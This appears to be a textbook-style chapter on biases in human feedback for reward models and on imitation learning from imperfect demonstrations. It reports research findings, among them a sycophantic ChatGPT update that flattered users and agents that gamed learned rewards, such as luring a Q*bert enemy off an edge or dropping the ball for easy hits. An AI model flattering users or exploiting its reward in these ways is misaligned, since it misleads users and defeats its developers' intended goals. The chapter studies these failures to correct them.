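OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update partly to user feedback. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,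 attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

Before release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. Those users' approval was a poor check, because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up are likely to prefer a flattering model in a trial too. OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and no published experiment separates the effect of the feedback buttons from that of the other changes.

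### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

Annotators can share a bias because they share a false belief. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car drives poorly, that preference can lead it to drive off the cliff.

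Their preference model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α[G(A) − G(B)])

where G(A) adds up how good the actions in clip A are compared with the agent's usual behaviour, assuming that it will go on to behave as the annotator expects. The constant α measures how consistently she chooses. Dandekar and colleagues call a belief ideal if the preferences it produces lead to the best agent that training can achieve. In a simplified setting without random error, if the annotator's estimates of the value of actions differ from the ideal by at most δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be up to ten times δ.

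They tested the idea with simulated annotators and an agent crossing a grid with two cliff squares. The agent made some moves at random, and the annotators assumed a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Rate annotators assumed | Agent 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
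| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents, but in this grid, underestimating a good agent's skill did more harm than overestimating a bad agent's. Assuming 30% random moves lowered the perfect agent's result by about 6 points, while assuming perfection lowered the clumsiest agent's result by only about 1.

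Real people's beliefs also affected their choices. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing, then asked everyone to compare faster and more cautious clips. Participants who saw the crash chose the cautious clips more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis included only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident in.

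### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) changed what people believed about the world rather than about the agent. In a randomized trial, 211 participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. The map showed either grass or ice, and written instructions told participants either that the ground was stable or that the elf might slip into nearby holes. The elf never moved, so participants could not learn from what happened to it.

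Participants chose between two routes, corrected a proposed route, and placed obstacles to make the elf replan. Telling them that the ground was stable shifted their feedback by about one standard deviation towards routes that suited stable ground. Changes in their risk ratings for a route beside the holes accounted for just over half of this shift on grass and a third on ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that this rating did not measure, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

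If people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is slippery, a standard reward model will learn that they like long routes. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections probably wouldn't fix this. However, the instructions in the experiment were much blunter than most real misunderstandings, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

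### Matched pairs

A developer can measure a suspected bias with pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. To test for length bias, a writer adds 200 words to an answer without changing its points, and annotators choose between the two versions, shown in random order. If they choose the longer version 73% of the time, its log-odds of being chosen are ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, or 0.5 per 100 added words. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.11.

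The same pairs can serve as training data. The developer replaces the annotators' choices with a soft label of 0.5, as for a tie.

To build matched pairs, the developer must identify the bias in advance and vary only the feature behind it. Varying one feature alone is hard, even with careful instructions. When Hosking and colleagues told models to write cautiously, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the other answers tended to become shorter. If a padded version contains a useful extra example, labelling the pair a tie trains the reward model to give no credit for examples.

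*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) instead uses reasons that accompany the preferences, and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the test data differ from the training data. Reasons might help correct biases that nobody thought to test for. But an annotator who mistakes length for thoroughness will give thoroughness as her reason, which won't reveal her bias toward length.

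### A bias term

The Bradley–Terry model can include the bias explicitly:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b × [n(A) − n(B)])

Here q is the quality score, n is the answer's length in hundreds of words, and b is the length bias. During training, the bias term accounts for the part of each choice that comes from length. After training, the developer drops the term and ranks answers by q alone. In the opening example, b = 0.5 and n(A) − n(B) = 2, so the term equals 1, which is A's whole lead. The two quality scores are therefore equal, and the model predicts that each answer would win half the time without the bias.

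Ordinary preference data can't determine b if the network can infer length from the text, because adding 0.2 × n to every quality score and lowering b by 0.2 leaves every predicted probability unchanged. The entire bias could therefore end up in q, and dropping the b term would then remove none of it. The developer can avoid this by measuring b with matched pairs and holding it fixed while training q.

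Estimating b from ordinary pairs instead risks removing real differences in quality, because longer answers are sometimes better. Suppose the bias is 0.5 per 100 words, and useful detail adds another 0.3 on average. A simple regression on length would estimate b as 0.8. If an answer is 200 words longer and is better by 0.6, its recorded lead is 1.6. Subtracting 0.8 × 2 reduces that lead to zero, so the corrected model gives the answer a 50% chance of winning when it should be 65%.

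The formula also assumes that each additional 100 words has the same effect. That can't be true at every length if people dislike answers that are long enough to become repetitive.

For flattery, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.36 if all replies that endorse the claim have one reward and all replies that correct it have another. The developer has to know which claims are false, since penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true ones. A word counter can measure length, but checking claims requires an expert or another model, which can make mistakes.

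### Separate outputs for quality and length

A reward model can also have two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the preferences, with extra loss terms that make the length output follow the word count and push the correlation between the quality output and length towards zero. Because a network produces the length output, it can represent a curved relationship, such as a preference for longer answers that fades after 300 words. The developer discards the length output after training.

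This design requires measuring the unwanted feature in every answer, but not estimating b. It relies on quality and length being unrelated in the training data. If useful detail makes longer answers better on average, forcing the correlation to zero removes that 0.3 per 100 words along with the bias. The damage is greatest on requests that need long answers, such as full instructions for installing a boiler.

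### Changing what annotators know

The previous remedies correct labels after people have given them, but better instructions might prevent some of the bias. In Hosking and colleagues' study, people who checked a list of possible errors before rating overall quality gave ratings that correlated more closely with those errors. Such a list makes annotators look for factual mistakes, but it may also make them neglect qualities that aren't on it.

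To correct annotators' beliefs about an agent, Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling them about its known limitations or regularly showing them how the current version behaves. The first option requires the developer to know those limitations, which is difficult before training has finished. The second may make annotators too cautious if they see an early, clumsy version, and in the grid experiment excessive caution was the more harmful mistake.

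*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studied whether researchers can influence people to express preferences the way a training method assumes. Labels collected this way should be easier to interpret, but too much influence would replace people's own standards with the researcher's. Instructions can also introduce a shared bias. Shaheen and colleagues' participants followed a warning about slippery ground even when the map showed grass. Similarly, annotators told to ignore length may mark down long answers even when they are better.

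AI judges also need careful instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with judges whose marking criteria either emphasized or de-emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasizing these values raised the model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

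### Checking for side effects

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or part of a word). The strongest penalty had these effects compared with no penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
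| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty made the model overconfident by discouraging hedging, which adds length. But they chose the size of the penalty themselves instead of matching it to a measured bias, so a milder correction might do less harm.

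The length penalty in the training experiment had no significant effect on sycophancy. A length penalty could in principle encourage flattery too, because it favors shorter answers. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that adjusts rewards for length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter ones. A correlation over all prompts can be close to zero even if the model is biased on each prompt, and training depends on the choice between answers to the same prompt.

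They prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or removes real quality, because training changes which answers the model writes. They recommend using the corrected reward to select new answers or train the model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together in the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had been published with all the evidence needed to show that it worked.

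## Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Annotators who rate or compare answers judge someone else's work, but a demonstrator does the task herself, so her slips, habits and tastes all become part of the label. A recorded lap of a racing game, for example, reflects how well the player drives, how she likes to drive and what she was trying to achieve. *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) uses recordings of 108 sessions of such a game. Players could stay on the track or cut corners across the grass, and many ran out of time before finishing three laps. Lap times measure speed, but when two laps are equally fast, neither is objectively the right one to imitate.

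### Imitation by maximum likelihood

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats each moment of a recording as a labelled example. The input is the situation, s, and the label is the action, a, that the demonstrator took. The policy gives each possible action a probability, π(a | s), and training minimizes the average of

L = −ln π(a | s)

over all the recorded moments. This is maximum likelihood: the best policy is the one that makes the recorded actions most probable.

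The result depends on which distributions the policy can represent. If it assumes that actions vary around a single best action in a normal distribution with a fixed spread, minimizing L is the same as minimizing squared error, and the best prediction is the average action. Suppose that one driver passes an obstacle on the left (−1) and another passes it on the right (+1). The squared error for steering a is

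(a + 1)² + (a − 1)² = 2a² + 2

which is lowest at a = 0, straight into the obstacle. More data doesn't solve the problem. If two-thirds of drivers pass on the left, the prediction moves only to −0.33, which may still hit the obstacle. Neither driver made a mistake, but averaging their actions produces one that nobody chose.

A policy can avoid this by predicting a distribution with more than one peak. A single normal distribution fitted to both drivers has a density of 0.24 at each recorded action and 0.40 at the obstacle. A mixture of two normal distributions, centred on −1 and +1 with standard deviations of 0.1, has a density of about 2 at each recorded action and almost zero at the obstacle. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can also represent several peaks. But a policy that draws a new action at every moment could still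 start left and then swerve right. To prevent this, it needs to take account of its earlier actions or choose the actions for several moments at once.

A policy with a flexible action distribution still copies bad driving. With unlimited data, the best-fitting policy takes each action as often as the demonstrators did, so if one driver in ten clips the obstacle, the policy will clip it in about one drive in ten. Always choosing the most common action removes rare mistakes but keeps common ones. Even a policy that errs in 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and an error can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers.

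### Weighting demonstrators by skill

If the recordings include demonstrator IDs, a model can estimate each person's skill and learn more from the skilled ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed a method called ILEED that estimates skill and the best policy together, much as Dawid and Skene estimated error rates and true answers together. When there are K possible actions, ILEED assumes that demonstrator i takes action a with probability

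ρᵢ π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/K

where ρᵢ is her skill. At ρᵢ = 1 she follows the best policy exactly, and at ρᵢ = 0 she acts at random. For continuous actions, lower skill widens the distribution instead.

Suppose there are four possible actions, and a demonstrator takes one to which the policy gives a probability of 0.05. The gradient of the loss with respect to that probability has size 12.9 if the demonstrator's skill is 0.9 and 0.95 if it is 0.2, so the same action has more than 13 times the influence when the more skilled demonstrator takes it.

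Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on recordings of six people using a simulated robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. An earlier study had graded two of them as better, two as okay and two as worse. The table compares ILEED's success rate with that study's results for behaviour cloning.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Cloning (%) | ILEED (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
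| Okay | 100 | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 100 | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 300 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

The average success rate rose from 61.6% to 66.4%. The gains were largest when both operators had the same grade, and there was no gain with all six operators. This is unexpected, because if ILEED worked by discounting less skilled operators, it should help most when skill varies most. The method may help for another reason when data are scarce. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the pattern could also be partly chance.

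Imperfect demonstrations can also be useful. In the cloning results, adding the worse operators' recordings to those of the better operators raised the success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%.

ILEED assumes that mistakes are random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ILEED on more systematic errors. They built six simulated demonstrators by mixing actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it, with the trained policy's share ranging from 10% to 90%. ILEED did slightly better than behavioral cloning on two of the four simulated robots and worse on the other two.

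LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator supplied each action. Suppose that Ann and Ben supplied the same number of actions, and that 80% of Ann's are good but only 30% of Ben's are. A good action then has a 73% chance of being Ann's, and a bad one has a 22% chance. The classifier's predictions therefore help to separate good actions from bad ones, although an expert has to check a few actions to establish which group is good. LEOS-IL then bases a reward on the estimated probability that an action is good, and trains the policy in the simulator to increase that reward.

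LEOS-IL earned at least twice the reward of every other method trained on the same mixed data. Cloning and ILEED couldn't practise in the simulator, but the methods that could also did much worse. But the test suited LEOS-IL, because all six demonstrators mixed the same good policy with the same bad one. Real demonstrators also differ in style. If Ann passes obstacles on the left and Ben on the right, the classifier can tell them apart without learning anything about quality, and LEOS-IL might treat one side as a mistake.

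### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrations, not to do better than the best of them. Ranking the demonstrations can reveal what the demonstrators were trying to achieve. If three recordings show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 metres, and people rank the longest walk first, a model can learn to reward distance. A robot trained with that reward may then walk 60 metres.

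*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX. This method trains a network to give each moment a reward, using the pairwise logistic loss so that clips from higher-ranked demonstrations receive a larger total. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the reward. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they used 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. The cloning method in the table learned from video alone, without a record of the demonstrators' actions.

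| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, but each figure is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. A ranking also doesn't fully explain why one demonstration is better than another. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, it matched the true score poorly, and the agent earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in no demonstration.

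Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from online workers, who watched pairs of demonstrations. They took the most common of six answers and discarded ties, but 12% to 37% of the resulting labels still contradicted the game score, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. The researchers created those errors by swapping neighbours in the ranking, which is milder than reversing random pairs.

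D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), generates its own rankings instead of asking people for them. It clones the demonstrations, runs the cloned policy with increasing amounts of random action, and assumes that more noise makes behaviour worse. T-REX then learns a reward from the resulting ranking. But random actions disrupt bad habits as well as good ones. If every demonstrator brakes too early, the least noisy runs do too, and the learned reward may favour early braking.

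### Selecting demonstrations by their effect

Another approach is to keep the demonstrations that make the trained policy more successful, whether or not they look skilful. Measuring each demonstration's effect by retraining the policy without it would take too much computation. Influence functions instead use gradients to estimate how the policy's success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training.

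In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) first train a policy on all the demonstrations and run it repeatedly, recording +1 for success and −1 for failure. For each demonstration, they estimate how much giving it extra weight in training would raise the log-probability of the actions in each run. They multiply this by the run's result and average over the runs to get the demonstration's score. For example, with two runs, if the extra weight raises the log-probability by 0.2 in the successful run and 0.5 in the failed one, the score is (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15, which makes the demonstration a candidate for removal.

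In one experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The policy trained on all the data always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID used 25 runs to choose the training data, success rose to between 84% and 88%. Each rate comes from 25 trials and has a standard error of about 7 points, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

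A competing filter that favours consistent demonstrations didn't fix the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so scored lower. The sliding demonstrations were fine when people recorded them, but their value changed with the bin, and a quality rating made in advance couldn't have predicted that.

The benefit of selection also depends on the task. In simulation, 15% of the demonstrations were enough to train a policy to lift an object, but removing almost any of them made the policy worse at placing the square nut. Beliaev and colleagues similarly found that cloning improved on the nut task as they added demonstrations from less skilled operators.

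CUPID requires trial runs, which can be slow or risky on a real robot. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduces QoQ, which uses a small set of good demonstrations instead. It favours training demonstrations whose gradients resemble those of the good set. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 recordings of a robot arm trying to grasp a banana, 40 of which were failures. With ten successful recordings as the good set, QoQ kept 60 demonstrations, and the resulting policy succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. Lee and colleagues gave QoQ the number of successful recordings, which a developer might not know.

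The choice of reference set also affects which styles of demonstration QoQ keeps. If all ten reference demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left, QoQ may discard equally good ones that pass on the right.

*ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's scoring approach to π₀, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Agia and colleagues had already found that data selected with a small policy also improved π₀, so a developer may be able to select data with less computation before training a large model.

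### Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used both demonstrations and preferences to train agents in nine games. The agent first imitated an expert game tester. It then practised with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, with new comparisons added throughout training. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons, favouring the clip with the higher game score.

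About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven games. Demonstrations helped most in games where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because most pairs of clips contained no reward and the annotator had no reason to prefer either clip. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations made the agent perform worse.

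Ibarz and colleagues also hired people to compare clips and observed error rates of 5% to 10%. When they added errors at these rates to the simulated labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. They had already allowed for mistakes in their loss by assuming that annotators answered at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5% in FA-DPO's formula. Performance might have fallen more with a plain logistic loss.

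The human labels had other problems besides slips. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, though the game score doesn't, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

### When to collect demonstrations, comparisons or both

Demonstrations are most useful when people can do the task well and a learner is unlikely to discover good behaviour by itself. Comparisons are better when people can recognize good work but not produce it, or when the goal is to exceed the demonstrators. If each condition applies at a different stage, a few demonstrations can get the learner started and comparisons can then improve it. TREND used this combination for its robot-arm tasks.

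Language models are usually trained in the same order, on written examples and then on comparisons. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a question instead of answering it, and comparing two such continuations gives little information about what makes a good answer. The written examples teach the model to produce replies worth comparing. The model predicts a distribution over the next word based on the text so far, so it doesn't have to average a terse writer's style with a wordy writer's. It can still learn both writers' factual errors and bad habits.

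Comparisons then let the model do better than the people who wrote its examples, and they usually take less time to collect than written examples. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that an annotator could compare 750 pairs of game clips an hour. Comparing long answers is much slower, but writing an expert answer can take hours. If the model's replies to some kind of request are all poor, the developer should go back to collecting written examples for that kind of request.

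Developers should record who wrote each example so that they can check whether a writer's work makes the model better or worse. This check is harder for a language model than for a robot, because a robot's grasp visibly succeeds or fails, but the quality of a reply is another subjective judgement. If developers score the replies with a reward model that favours long answers, the scores will also favour the wordiest writers.
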